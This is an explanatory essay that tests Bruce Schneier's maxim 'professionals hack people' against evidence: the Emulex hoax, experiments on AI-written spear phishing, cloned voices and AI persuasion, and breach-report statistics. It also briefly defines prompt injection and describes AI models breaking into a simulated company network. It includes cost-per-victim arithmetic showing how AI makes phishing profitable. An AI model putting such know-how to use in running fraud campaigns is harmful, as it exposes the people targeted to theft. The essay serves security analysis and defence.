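# "Amateurs hack systems, professionals hack people": Schneier's maxim and manipulation by AI

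## What Schneier wrote in 2000 and what the maxim claims

"Amateurs hack systems, professionals hack people" is a well-known maxim of computer security. Quotation sites and security trainers credit it to Bruce Schneier, an American cryptographer and writer on security. The maxim contrasts attacks on the machine itself, usually through a software flaw, with social engineering, which means deceiving or pressuring a person to get into a computer system or to get money or data. AI models can write plausible lies and imitate voices for very little money, but they can also find and exploit software flaws, so it is not obvious which kind of attack they help more.

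Phishing is social engineering through deceptive messages sent to many people. Schneier (2003), in *Are you sophisticated enough to recognize an Internet scam?*, described a typical case in which e-mails that looked like PayPal's linked to a site that also looked like PayPal's and asked for the password. Spear phishing tailors the message to one person, and voice phishing is phishing by telephone or voice message. A pretext is the invented story that makes the request seem normal. Schneier and Raghavan (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, recall a man who, in the 1990s and 2000s, telephoned fast-food restaurants, said he was a police officer, and talked managers into strip-searching their employees. A voice clone, synthetic speech that sounds like a particular real person, would let such a caller pose as somebody the manager knows.

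### The essay on semantic attacks

Schneier's published wording differs slightly from the maxim: "Only amateurs attack machines; professionals target people." The sentence comes at the end of an essay on hoaxes in the 15 October issue of his monthly newsletter, *Crypto-Gram* (Schneier, 2000). ZDNet News had published a nearly identical version of the essay, *The Third Wave of Network Attacks* (Schneier, 2000), twelve days earlier, with the same sentence.

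The popular wording is in neither version. QuoteProject's *Bruce Schneier* and *Powerful security awareness quotes*, from the security training company Infosec Institute, both print it under his name without a source. Schneier used the 2000 wording when he quoted himself two decades later in his book *A Hacker's Mind*, according to the extracts on Goodreads' *A Hacker's Mind Quotes*. So the popular version is probably somebody else's paraphrase. He has been misquoted before. In *Schneier Misquote* (2008), he disowned a line about terrorists and government, and guessed that someone might have reworded a reader's comment on his blog and put his name to it.

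The paraphrase is close enough, but people usually quote it without the essay's next sentence, in which Schneier wrote that any solution would have to "target the people problem, not the math problem."

His main example was a hoax of 25 August 2000 against Emulex, a technology company in California. *Litigation Release No. 16671* (2000), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the hoax. Mark Jakob, a 23-year-old college student, had sold 3,000 Emulex shares short at about $80, betting that the price would fall. The price instead rose above $113, leaving him with a loss of more than $97,000. On the evening of 24 August, he e-mailed a press release from a college computer to Internet Wire, a press release distributor where he had worked until recently. He used an alias and claimed to act for Emulex. According to the press release, Emulex's chief executive had resigned,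 the SEC was investigating the company's accounts, and the company would restate its profit as a loss.

Internet Wire issued it at 9:30 the next morning, and a news service ran a headline at 10:13. Over the next 16 minutes, 2.3 million shares traded and the price fell to $43, at which point Nasdaq halted trading. The shares closed that day at $105.75. The SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001) records that Jakob made over $241,000 from the hoax and was later sentenced to 44 months in prison.

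Schneier wrote that the share price fell 61% and the company lost $2.54 billion of market value for a few hours. The SEC puts the loss at $2.2 billion. The figures seem to differ because Schneier counted from $113, which E-Commerce Times' *Arrest Made in High-Tech Stock Hoax* gives as the previous day's close, while the SEC counted from $103.94, the price when the fall began.

Jakob did not have to guess a password or exploit any software. Schneier used the case to introduce what he called the third wave of network attacks, in a scheme he took from Martin Libicki, a writer on the future of warfare:

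- Physical attacks hit computers, wires and electronics. Schneier thought engineers largely knew how to deal with these, through redundancy and through protocols that do not depend on any one machine.
- Syntactic attacks hit the operating logic of computers and networks: software vulnerabilities, weak cryptography, floods of traffic that put a service out of action. Most computer security work in 2000 was about these.
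- Semantic attacks hit the meaning that people give to content.

Thompson and Guillory (2025), in *The history of the semantic hacking project and the lessons it teaches*, trace the term "semantic attack" to Libicki's work of 1994. *Semantic attacks* (2001) quotes a useful test from a later Libicki paper: the system under attack appears to work correctly, but its answers do not match reality. The Internet Wire case fits this test well because the distribution system worked as its builders intended, but the press release it distributed was false.

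Techdirt's *Fraud Is The Next Wave Of Network Attacks* immediately objected to the word "wave", pointing out that people have always targeted other people with fraud. Schneier had acknowledged this in the essay, but he thought networks now let one anonymous person reach enormous numbers of people at almost no cost.

He also warned against expecting cryptography, and digital signatures in particular, to solve the problem. A digital signature lets a recipient check that a message came from the holder of a certain key and that nobody has altered it since. One would have stopped Jakob if Internet Wire had refused every release without a valid Emulex signature. But Internet Wire did not check the release's origin at all, and a signature only protects a recipient who looks for it. A signature would have helped even less with the news services that repeated the story, because they really had received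 it from Internet Wire, and Internet Wire's own signature would have been valid on the false report.

Libicki's *The Mesh and the Net* (1994), the work Schneier credits, argues that a signature is only as good as the link between the key and the person. Libicki expected people to establish that link through networks of trust. He also predicted that technology would make fake video and recordings indistinguishable from real ones.

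The contrast between machines and people in the essay's last lines leaves out attacks that feed lies to a machine, which Schneier included in his third wave. He thought semantic attacks were worse against computers than against people, because a program cannot look for corroboration as a person does by instinct. He noted that the investors who lost most in the Emulex hoax were those with preprogrammed sell orders. Prompt injection, where an outsider's text gets an AI model to follow the outsider's instructions, is a recent form of this kind of attack.

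### Three claims in two sentences

Taken together, the famous sentence and the one after it make three claims:

- Skilled attackers prefer to go after people.
- People are an easier way in than machines.
- Remedies have to deal with people.

The Emulex case is evidence that people are easy to attack, since a student with an e-mail account was able to cut the company's market value by $2 billion. It does not support the claim about skilled attackers. Schneier called the hoax amateurish and wrote that its perpetrator was caught in under a day, though *FBI nabs Emulex suspect* (Richtmyer, 2000) reported that the FBI arrested Jakob on 31 August, six days after the hoax. The leading example in an essay that ends with "professionals target people" is therefore an amateur who targeted people. This does not contradict the sentence, because Schneier never wrote that *only* professionals target people.

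The usual reason to expect the first two claims to be true is that attackers take whichever working route needs the fewest resources. Heartfield and Loukas (2015) give the standard version of this argument in *A Taxonomy of Attacks and a Survey of Defense Mechanisms*, citing Schneier: security people often see the user as the "weakest link", because an attacker who gets a user to hand over a password bypasses even the strongest technical protection.

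A little arithmetic makes the reasoning clearer. Suppose one attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The attacker then needs 1/*p* attempts on average, and each success costs *c*/*p*. A message that costs one cent and fools one recipient in a thousand works out at ten dollars per victim. The attacker should go through people when

*c*(people) / *p*(people) < *c*(machine) / *p*(machine).

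This leaves out the risk of arrest and the value of the target. It also leaves out reuse, which matters a good deal for machines. A flaw in popular software may be hard to find, but the finder can use it against everyone who runs that software, and so can anybody who learns of it later.

On this reasoning, the maxim is true when attacking people costs less than attacking systems. Either cost can change, so the maxim is not a law about human nature. Better software makes systems more expensive to attack and pushes attackers towards people. This is roughly what Schneier expected in 2000, when he hoped that detection and response would bring syntactic attacks under some control. AI can lower both costs. If it made both kinds of attack ten times cheaper, there would be more of each, but attackers would have no new reason to prefer people. Evidence that AI makes phishing cheap therefore needs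 to be compared with evidence of how much it lowers the cost of attacking systems.

The claim about skilled attackers depends on a further step, which is weak. Skill also reduces the effort of attacking machines, probably more than it reduces the effort of deceiving people, since almost anyone can send a lying e-mail and few people can find a new flaw in an operating system. Judging by effort alone, one might expect amateurs to attack people and professionals to use whatever method suits the target. Perhaps Schneier had in mind amateurs who reuse other people's tools. The same issue of *Crypto-Gram* has a news item about someone who broke into 168 websites through a vulnerability that others had been using for weeks and months.

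As a universal statement, "only amateurs attack machines" is false, and Schneier's own later work contains one of the clearest counterexamples. Schneier (2021), in *The Coming AI Hackers*, describes how the Chinese military broke into the credit bureau Equifax in 2017 through a vulnerability in Apache Struts, a software package. The intruders then found usernames and passwords that took them further into the network, and over four months they downloaded personal information about 147 million people. These were not amateurs, so the maxim can be true only as a claim about what skilled attackers do most often, or do first.

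### Whether the maxim blames the victim

"Remedies have to deal with people" can mean that people should change, through training and vigilance, or that designers should build systems that stay safe when people behave as they normally do. Critics of calling people the "weakest link" worry that in practice it always ends up meaning the first, and that saying "professionals hack people" gives organisations someone to blame after a breach. A company that sells security training has the line on its website.

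Schneier's record on this is mixed. He already opposed shifting the blame in October 2000, when he attacked the bank HSBC for terms that made online customers liable for losses if they broke its security rules. The piece, headed "How to blame the victim", ran in the same newsletter as the essay. He argued that the bank should pay, because whoever pays for a failure has a reason to prevent it. But three years later he seemed to want better users. He wrote in the *Mercury News* that defence against semantic attacks would take "education, experience and skepticism", and that too many internet users were short of all three.

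By 2009 Schneier had changed his emphasis. In *Blaming The User Is Easy*, he explained why good security habits do not stick. People learn from immediate harm, but someone who ignores a software update or picks a poor password usually suffers nothing. The security measure is a daily nuisance, so people work around it. His example was the permission prompt in Windows Vista, which appeared so often, and so rarely mattered, that users clicked it away. He still thought education was worthwhile, but he argued that a system that needs its users to do the right thing was "doomed to fail". Designers, he wrote, should assume uneducated users and take security decisions out of their hands where they could.

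Schneier (2016) went further in *Stop Trying to Fix the User*, arguing that plugging in a USB stick should be safe. Security researchers, he wrote, like to scatter USB sticks around an organisation's grounds, count how many people plug one in, and conclude that everyone needs more training. He thought clicking a link should be safe too, since the industry had spent twenty years teaching people to click links and could not now train them to stop. He preferred measures that require nothing of the user, such as automatic updates, or opening a document in an online service where malicious code cannot reach the user's own computer.

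One reader of the blog version, Schneier's *Security Design*, objected by asking whether a company should really stop warning its staff about calls and e-mails that claim the chief executive wants money wired. Another replied to the advocates of education with a list of difficulties, among them that attackers adapt to whatever their targets have learned, and that a hospital worker who waits too long over a message may do more harm than one who opens it. The objection about wire transfers is fair. No sandbox can contain a payment that an authorised employee makes on purpose, and the 2016 essay says little about that kind of fraud. But Schneier's principle still applies if the safeguard is in the payment procedure, for example a rule that no single message or call can release the money. Trials can measure how much warnings and training add to such rules.

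*Usable Security at Luxury Hotels*, Schneier's post of 16 November 2026, describes a clearer case of the same problem. Attackers used a fake booking request to get into a hotel's reservations inbox, where they copied genuine refund requests and used them to get fraudulent ones approved. The standard advice not to click on links is useless to a reservations desk, because its job is to answer e-mail from strangers, and a hotel that puts guests first punishes employees who hesitate. Responsibility for security was also divided between the hotel's owner, its operator and the brand, so nobody was accountable and it was convenient to blame the staff.

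In an older interview, CIO Insight's *Bruce Schneier on IT Insecurity*, Schneier said that companies want friendly and helpful employees, so they will have to put up with some social engineering and should look for controls that limit the damage. At the hotel, such a control would apply to refunds, since the front desk staff cannot stop opening mail.

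## Experiments on phishing, cloned voices and persuasion by AI

Researchers have measured the cost and success rate of AI phishing. For cloned voices and persuasion, they have mostly measured effects that fall short of fraud, such as whether a listener thinks two recordings are of the same person.

### How often people click

Schneier is a co-author of one of the main phishing experiments. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, recruited 101 people in and around universities, split them at random into four groups of about 25, and sent everyone an e-mail with a link. The share who clicked, called the click-through rate, depended on the kind of message:

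- Ordinary spam, lightly adapted: 12%.
- A message that the researchers wrote themselves as experts, drawing on the literature about phishing and persuasion: 54%.
- Messages from an AI tool that looked each person up on the web, compiled a profile and wrote to them individually, with no human help: 54%.
- Messages from the same tool after two researchers had checked them and corrected some: 56%.

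The tool's profiles were accurate and detailed enough in 88% of cases. In 4% it had profiled the wrong person.

Personalised AI messages clearly beat spam here, but their tie with human experts is weak evidence that AI matches them. Only 24 people received the expert message and 13 clicked, so its true click rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 72%. The experts also wrote only one message, about a research project broad enough to interest most academics, and sent it to their whole group. The experiment therefore compared individually researched AI messages with a human form letter. In addition, 11 of the 24 copies had a formatting fault, and eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the other 13.

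The study's design probably raised the rates. The recruits had told the researchers their affiliation and field, which made them easy to look up, and they had signed up for what the researchers called targeted marketing e-mails. But the AI models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger test on the 7,741 employees of a German university, as part of its regular phishing training. Their tool started with only an e-mail address and used open models that run on a single graphics card. Personalised AI messages got 10.0% of recipients to click, compared with 3.7% for a generic AI message and 4.1% for a generic human one. A researcher with phishing expertise also wrote individual messages to 100 employees, spending seven minutes on each. Of these employees,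 24.2% clicked, more than twice the rate for the personalised AI messages, though the AI models were fairly small.

Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation almost tripled the click rate, which probably overstates its effect. Only 4,010 employees had public information that the tool could use, and most of the generic messages went to employees without it, who seem to click less in general. In small control groups of people with public information, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked on generic messages, or about 6% on average. The click rate for personalised messages was somewhat less than double that average.

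More information did not help either. People with the longest profiles clicked least, at 6.3%, compared with over 12% for the rest. When the models had a lot of material, they tended to paraphrase it, so their e-mails contained fewer concrete details about the recipient.

The type of detail also matters. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the US about their jobs and had GPT-4o write phishing e-mails to them at four levels of detail. The lowest level mentioned only the workplace, and the highest also used the person's name, job title and duties and mentioned a coworker and a shared project. Participants knew the messages were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was and chose whether they would open the link or investigate, delete or report the message.

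Across 1,436 ratings, the odds of choosing to open the link rose by 28% per level, which would raise a 32% chance to about 37%. Only the highest level differed clearly from the lowest. Wrong details backfired. For example, one participant recognized a message as fake because it mentioned lesson plans, which were not part of their job.

| Study | Setting | Least personal messages | Most personal AI messages | Human-written |
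| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heiding and colleagues | Own inbox, recruits expecting e-mail | 12% | 54% | 54% (one message for all) |
| Czybik and colleagues | Work inbox, staff warned of an exercise | 3.7–4.1% | 10.0% | 24.2% (individual messages) |
| Francia and colleagues | Survey, stated intention only | 31.9% | 43.0% | none |

The levels differ so much because the studies measure different things. In a work inbox, some people never read the message, and the university had warned its staff no more than a few weeks earlier to expect phishing and delete anything suspicious. In the survey, participants had to read every message and choose a response, ignoring it was not an option, and opening the link had no consequences. The recruits in the Heiding experiment were somewhere in between, and even plain spam succeeded about three times as often with them as generic phishing did with the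 university's staff. Comparisons within a study are therefore safer than comparisons across studies. The field study gives the best guess of the three at a criminal's success rate, although it treats 10% as a lower bound because staff had been warned and the models were small.

### What a message costs and what it earns

For a criminal, the click rate matters less than the profit, which for one message is on average

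success rate × gain − cost.

In an example with invented numbers, 2% of messages succeed and each success brings in $100, so a message brings in $2 on average. A message that costs $10 to research by hand loses $8, while one that AI researches for $0.10 earns $1.90. The AI is no more persuasive than the human, but its lower cost turns a loss into a profit. It also widens the choice of victims, because a message researched by hand is profitable only if a success brings in more than $500, while the AI's message is profitable above $5.

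The measured costs are even lower. Heiding and colleagues needed about 34 minutes to research one person and write to them by hand, while their tool did the same for about four cents. Czybik and colleagues reported a cost of three cents per message.

Heiding and colleagues built a fuller version of this calculation. They assumed that a successful attack brings in $136, an average from industry estimates. They had no good data on how often a click leads to money, so they used the rates of 0.6%, 2.35% and 7.9% at which legitimate online marketing turns clicks into sales. At the middle rate, a personalised message brings in about $1.70. Half an hour of an expert's time at the average US wage costs $17, so the expert loses money. For the AI message, they count one minute of human time plus five cents, which leaves a profit of a little over a dollar.

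Their headline estimate is that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable in large campaigns, but they state this figure without deriving it. For an attacker on the world average wage, AI and the expert both make money in only two cases, and the results imply that hourly profit with AI is 36 times the expert's in one and about 80 times in the other. Building the tool would cost roughly $16,000, which an attacker would recover after about 2,800 messages at the highest conversion rate and 46,000 at the lowest.

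The authors acknowledge that they leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, so these profits are probably too high. Their comparison also counts half an hour of the expert's time per e-mail, but in their experiment one expert e-mail went to 24 people. That is 75 seconds per person, about the same as the time they count for the AI, so most of the AI's cost advantage disappears for a group as uniform as theirs. The advantage returns when the targets are numerous and varied, which is the case the authors have in mind, because no single message will interest all of them.

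### Using AI to catch phishing

Defenders can use the same models to detect phishing. Heiding and colleagues gave 381 e-mails to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which detected 97.25% of the phishing and raised no false alarms. It caught all of the AI-written messages and 81% of the ordinary phishing, which came from public collections and an author's inbox. But GPT-4o, given the same instructions, flagged only 15% of the AI messages that the researchers had sent to their recruits.

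The absence of false alarms is weak evidence, because only 18 of the 381 e-mails were legitimate. A model that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate mail would still have about a one in twenty chance of passing this test. False alarms matter because most mail is harmless. If 1% of e-mail is phishing, the estimate used in the paper, a false alarm rate of 5% would mean about five false alarms for every phishing message caught. The phishing messages were also not very varied, since the researchers' own tool and prompts produced 301 of the 363. Claude often gave the sender's address as its reason for suspicion, but that clue is missing when an attacker writes from a real account.

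Existing filters did far worse. When Czybik and colleagues ran 3,949 of their e-mails through the university's commercial spam filter and threat management system, it flagged one. Language models look much better, and Heiding and colleagues estimate that using them to screen a thousand e-mails costs between $3 and $9. But it would take a test with thousands of legitimate messages to find out whether the models wrongly flag too many for an office to use them.

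### Telling a cloned voice from a real one

For *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid cloned the voices of 220 people with a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. They played pairs of short clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, listeners said yes about 80% of the time. The typical listener said yes to only 11% of pairs in which two different people had similar voices, so listeners were not just saying yes to everything.

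Another 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Earlier studies, which used weaker cloning tools, found accuracy of 70% to 80%.

In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), listeners' results were even closer to guessing. In one experiment, 50 listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human. In another, with 50 new listeners, the figures were 70% and 72%. The researchers had removed breaths and background noise from all the recordings, which may have made the real voices sound less real.

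A newer test, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), collected almost 125,000 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 public figures. Listeners took a clone and a real recording for the same person 59% of the time, compared with 69% for two real recordings of one person made on different occasions. People's voices vary, and listeners often hear that variation as a change of speaker. Judging callers by ear is therefore a poor security check, because someone who did so would reject the clone 41% of the time and the real person 31% of the time.

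It is unclear how well these results apply to a fraudulent call. Lavan and colleagues used only strangers' voices, and Tang and Groh's listeners could name the speaker in only about a fifth of trials. An employee who talks to the same manager every day may do better. But the listeners knew they had to judge the voice, and in the matching tests they had just heard a real recording to compare it with. An employee who picks up the phone has neither advantage, and the caller's pretext gives them something else to think about. None of the three studies measured whether people act on a request made in a cloned voice.

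### Persuasion in conversation

The largest experiments are on persuasion. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 people in the UK chatted with one of 19 models about a political issue. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the chat, which lasted nine minutes on average. The most advanced models moved opinion by roughly 9 to 12 points compared with a control group. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of chatting with GPT-4o remained.

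Several things made the models more persuasive:

- A conversation worked 41% to 52% better than a written message of 200 words.
- Extra training aimed at persuasion added up to 51%.
- Telling the model to use facts and evidence added 27% compared with simply telling it to be persuasive.
- Ten times more computing power in training added about 1.6 points.

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Personalisation added less than half a point on average, which is odd given the phishing results. The difference may arise because personal details in a phishing e-mail, such as a coworker's name, make the sender seem genuine. In a political argument nobody doubts who is talking, so personal details don't help in that way.

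A later study, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), compared AI's effects on opinions and actions. It used similar conversations to get people to sign real petitions with their name and e-mail address. Across two experiments with 14,779 people, the AI raised signing by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points. Across versions of the AI, the researchers found no correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing. Arguing from facts was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, but increased signing mainly among people who already did.

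AI can also persuade people to give away small amounts of money. In an experiment from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and a professional canvassing firm each tried to persuade people to donate from a £1 bonus. Claude raised about 15 pence more per person than the firm.

The researchers paid these participants to have the conversation, and the participants had little to lose by signing a petition or giving away part of a small bonus. A clerk targeted by a fraudster has other work to do, may need a second signature to send money, and could lose their job. So one cannot apply an effect of 10 or 20 points from these studies to payment fraud.

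The fraudster's task is easier in one respect, because the clerk already thinks that invoices should be paid and only has to believe that this one is genuine. That is more like getting a supporter to sign than converting an opponent, and the AI's effect on action was mostly among supporters. How well a model shifts political opinions is therefore probably a poor guide to how well it would defraud a clerk, and an estimate based on it could be too high or too low.

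### What training can do

Czybik and colleagues cite some studies that found staff training effective and others that found little effect. In their data, generic phishing at the university drew clicks from 5.3% and 7.0% of recipients in two exercises in 2024, and a similar message drew 4.1% in the new study. Training may have lowered the rate, but so may holidays and unused accounts. Czybik and colleagues also cite an experiment by Baillon and colleagues in which people who had received no warning clicked more, so a recent warning probably helps too. Yet after regular training and a warning, 10.0% of the university's staff clicked when sent personalised AI messages.

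Suppose better training cut that to 0.1%, a hundredth of the measured rate. An attacker who wrote to the 3,310 people in the personalised group would spend about $100 and could still expect three clicks. The chance of getting none would be about 4%. Training alone therefore cannot protect an organisation of this size if a single click lets an attacker in. It can reduce the number of incidents security staff have to handle, and it may do more against frauds that need one particular employee to make a mistake.

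This supports Schneier's case for fixing the design before the user, and Czybik and colleagues largely agree. They still recommend teaching staff about personalised phishing, but they consider technical controls the most reliable protection. These controls include a second login factor, so that a stolen password is not enough to log in, and tight limits on what each account can access.

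## How often real attacks go through people

Experiments can show how people respond to attempts to deceive them, but not how often real intruders make such attempts. The best evidence of how often they do comes from two large annual reports on break-ins. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches from November 2024 to October 2025, and its almost one hundred contributors include police forces, insurers and forensics firms. *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on the break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident response business, investigated in 2025. Both companies sell security services, so they have an interest in alarming their readers. But they sell protection against both attacks on people and attacks on systems, so they have a less obvious interest in exaggerating one kind.

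### How intruders first got in

Investigators call the first way into a system the initial access vector. These are the main ones:

| Way in | Verizon | Mandiant, all cases | Mandiant, cloud systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software flaw | 31% | 32% | 6% |
| Phishing message | 16% | 6% (e-mail only) | 15% (e-mail only) |
| Live deception, mostly by phone | 6% | 11% | 23% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% | 16% |
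| Insider | left out | 6% | 14% |
| Break-in at another company | counted separately | 5% | 17% |

Verizon's shares exclude breaches caused by an employee's error or misuse of access, and Mandiant's exclude cases in which investigators never found how the attackers got in.

Software flaws are the most common route of attack in both Verizon's and Mandiant's records. Phishing and live deception together account for 22% of the breaches in Verizon's records and 17% of the cases in Mandiant's, so the maxim looks wrong as a claim about what attackers do most often.

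The gap is less certain than it looks because, as Verizon notes, investigators often cannot tell whether a stolen password came from phishing, malicious software or an old leak. If every stolen password had come from a deceived person, deception would be the way in for 35% of Verizon's breaches, slightly ahead of software flaws.

Something similar is true of Mandiant's figures. Most of the insiders in its cases were North Koreans who had deceived recruiters to get IT jobs under false identities. Another 8% of cases began with compromised websites or malicious advertisements, many of which trick people into installing something. Adding both groups raises the share of cases that began with people to 31%, about the same as the share that began with software flaws.

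The records also count each victim separately. In 2025 a criminal group used one previously unknown flaw in Oracle's business software to compromise more than 100 organisations, according to Verizon. That single decision to attack machines can add over a hundred breaches to the total, while a caller who deceives help desks has to do it again for each victim. The share of attackers who choose to attack machines may therefore be well below 31%.

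### Why 31% and 62% are both true

Verizon also reports that 62% of breaches involved what it calls the human element, which seems to favour the maxim. This is compatible with the 31%, because that figure describes only the first step of a breach, while the 62% covers anything a person unintentionally contributed at any stage. If an intruder enters through an unpatched server and then sends phishing e-mails from an employee's mailbox, the breach counts towards both figures. Both could be true even without any overlap, since they add up to 93%.

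The human element is also much broader than deception. Verizon recorded a social attack, meaning deception, manipulation or intimidation, in only 21% of breaches. About two thirds of the human element must therefore be something else, such as lost laptops, records sent to the wrong person and, probably, many stolen passwords. Sending records to the wrong person is a mistake that involves no attacker. The 62% figure is a good reason to design systems around human error, but it is weak evidence about whether professionals hack people.

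### Why cloud systems are different

In cloud systems the order is reversed. Attackers got in through voice or e-mail phishing in 38% of the cloud cases that Mandiant investigated, and through software flaws in 6%.

A plausible reason is that a cloud provider repairs its software for all customers at once, which leaves attackers few old flaws to use, while every employee still has a login that the help desk can reset. One group that Mandiant tracks phoned help desks, posed as employees, and asked for new passwords and changes to the second login factor. Another persuaded employees by phone to approve a malicious copy of a legitimate application, which then had access to the company's data. The companies later received extortion demands.

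Software flaws were the way in for 27% of ransomware cases, and phishing of either kind for at most 3%. The largest group, 30%, began with access that a different intruder had already gained, most often through a compromised website. Some of those earlier intrusions will have involved trickery, but the ransomware group itself did not need to deceive anyone.

This fits the maxim's reasoning that attackers choose the easier method. They phone people to deceive them when the software is well maintained, and otherwise exploit its flaws.

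### Whether professionals prefer people

Neither record classifies attackers by skill, so neither is a direct test of the maxim's claim about professionals. The closest substitute is motive. Government spies are usually well funded and patient, so most of them should count as professionals, but many criminals should too.

About 25% of espionage incidents involved social engineering, according to Verizon. That is only slightly more than the 21% of all breaches that involved a social attack. If professionals mainly targeted people, the espionage figure should be much higher.

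A comparison of industries points the same way. Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) gives both motives and ways in for six of them:

| Industry | Breaches with an espionage motive | Began with a software flaw | Began with phishing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Healthcare | 2% | 20% | 14% |
| Finance | 3% | 22% | 20% |
| Manufacturing | 15% | 38% | 13% |
| Retail | 19% | 42% | 9% |
| Education | 21% | 34% | 22% |
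| Public administration | 33% | 40% | 20% |

Attacks through software flaws are clearly more common in industries that face more espionage, while phishing shows no such pattern. This is weak evidence, because the industries also differ in the software they run and how much they spend on maintaining it, and because criminals ran the Oracle campaign, which hit education especially hard. Still, the pattern is the opposite of what one would expect from the maxim.

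Counting undiscovered attacks probably would not support the maxim. Spies go unnoticed for longer than most intruders, and the median espionage case in Mandiant's data lasted 122 days before anyone detected it. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes a group of intrusions that lasted almost 400 days, while companies typically keep their logs for 90. When an intrusion outlasts the logs, the evidence of how the intruder got in is gone, and the percentages leave the case out. The intruders in that group hid in network equipment that ordinary security software cannot monitor, so the missing cases may well include many attacks on machines.

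The best evidence for the maxim is North Korea's programme of placing IT workers in foreign companies, a professional state operation that works by deceiving people. Verizon estimates that the workers have used around 15,000 stolen identities, typically three to five each at any one time, which would put their number in the low thousands. They pass real technical interviews, and accomplices keep their company laptops in the country where they claim to live. Some employers counted them among their best new recruits. However, most of the workers seem to be there for the salary, and Verizon could not confirm that they give government hackers access.

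### What part AI played

Mandiant attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and systemic failures. It found attackers using AI in 2025 to research targets, carry out social engineering and write malware, but it does not consider that year's breaches the direct result of AI.

Verizon analysed data from Anthropic on 793 users whom Anthropic had acted against for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and February 2026. Of the techniques for getting into a system that these users worked on with AI, 44% were phishing and 32% were exploiting software flaws. Yet phishing's share of real breaches has hardly changed in recent years, so Verizon infers that AI may not be making phishing more successful against organisations.

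That inference is weaker than it sounds, because if AI increased phishing and other attacks by the same proportion, phishing's share would stay the same while the number of victims rose. The data also cover only the 793 users whom one company caught. Fewer than 1% of them fell into its two highest risk categories, so most were unremarkable attackers.

AI may be part of the reason that software flaws rose as a way in, from 20% to 31% in a year. Verizon's press release *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) credits AI with cutting the time attackers need to exploit a known flaw from months to hours. The report also gives the more ordinary explanation that organisations fell behind with repairs. The US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. In 2025 organisations completely repaired 26% of the listed flaws found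 on their systems, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full repair rose from 32 to 43 days, and the median organisation had 16 such flaws to repair, up from 11.

About 80% of the flaws that attackers used almost every day had been public since before 2024, long enough that nobody needs AI to exploit them.

The three flaws Mandiant encountered most often were all exploited before a patch existed. Kutscher puts the average time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, meaning attacks began, on average, a week before the patch came out. Faster patching would not have stopped those first attacks, and the records do not show whether AI helped find the flaws.

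Both records also end before the most capable models of 2026 appeared, so they are poor evidence of how AI affects attacks now.

### Fraud and theft

Verizon counts a breach only when data has reached someone unauthorised, so its 22,000 breaches may not include a company that lost a great deal of money by making a payment ordered by someone posing as its chief executive. Verizon also excludes fraud against private individuals. Deception matters most in these kinds of crime, so the records understate how much harm comes from attacks on people.

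A US indictment of November 2026 alleges a $129 million fraud of this kind that relied on faked chief executives and lawyers. Such a fraud may involve no machine to attack, because a person holds the authority to send the money.

ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports on an IBM study of 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. Phishing by voice or text message featured in 17% of the attacks, at an average cost of $5.29 million, and social engineering such as posing as help desk staff featured in 13%, at $5.23 million. The article describes these breaches as among the most damaging, although both averages are below the $6 million in its headline.

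In a survey by the research firm Gartner, 41% of security chiefs reported a deepfake incident. This figure is a poor measure of losses, because an incident can be a failed attempt and security chiefs can report only the fakes that somebody noticed.

The largest recent theft combined both kinds of attack. In late October 2026, hackers took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). According to a November 2026 Futurism report on Binance's own investigation, the attackers prepared for months, holding sham job interviews and hijacking an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal points out that the tool belonged to Binance and argues that nothing else in the attack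 was new or needed AI.

The theft supports part of the maxim, because very capable attackers chose to spend time deceiving people. But they also attacked a machine, and a record that classifies each case by its first step would omit half of what they did.

### AI has made attacks on machines cheap

The strongest case against the maxim today comes from tests of AI models on computer networks. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. In every completed run, the two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network without human help, though its builders had hardened it and planted no weaknesses. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

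That would pay for about five hours of work at the average US wage, and people who can break into a hardened network earn far more than average. Progress has also been fast. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded on this network, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April 2026.

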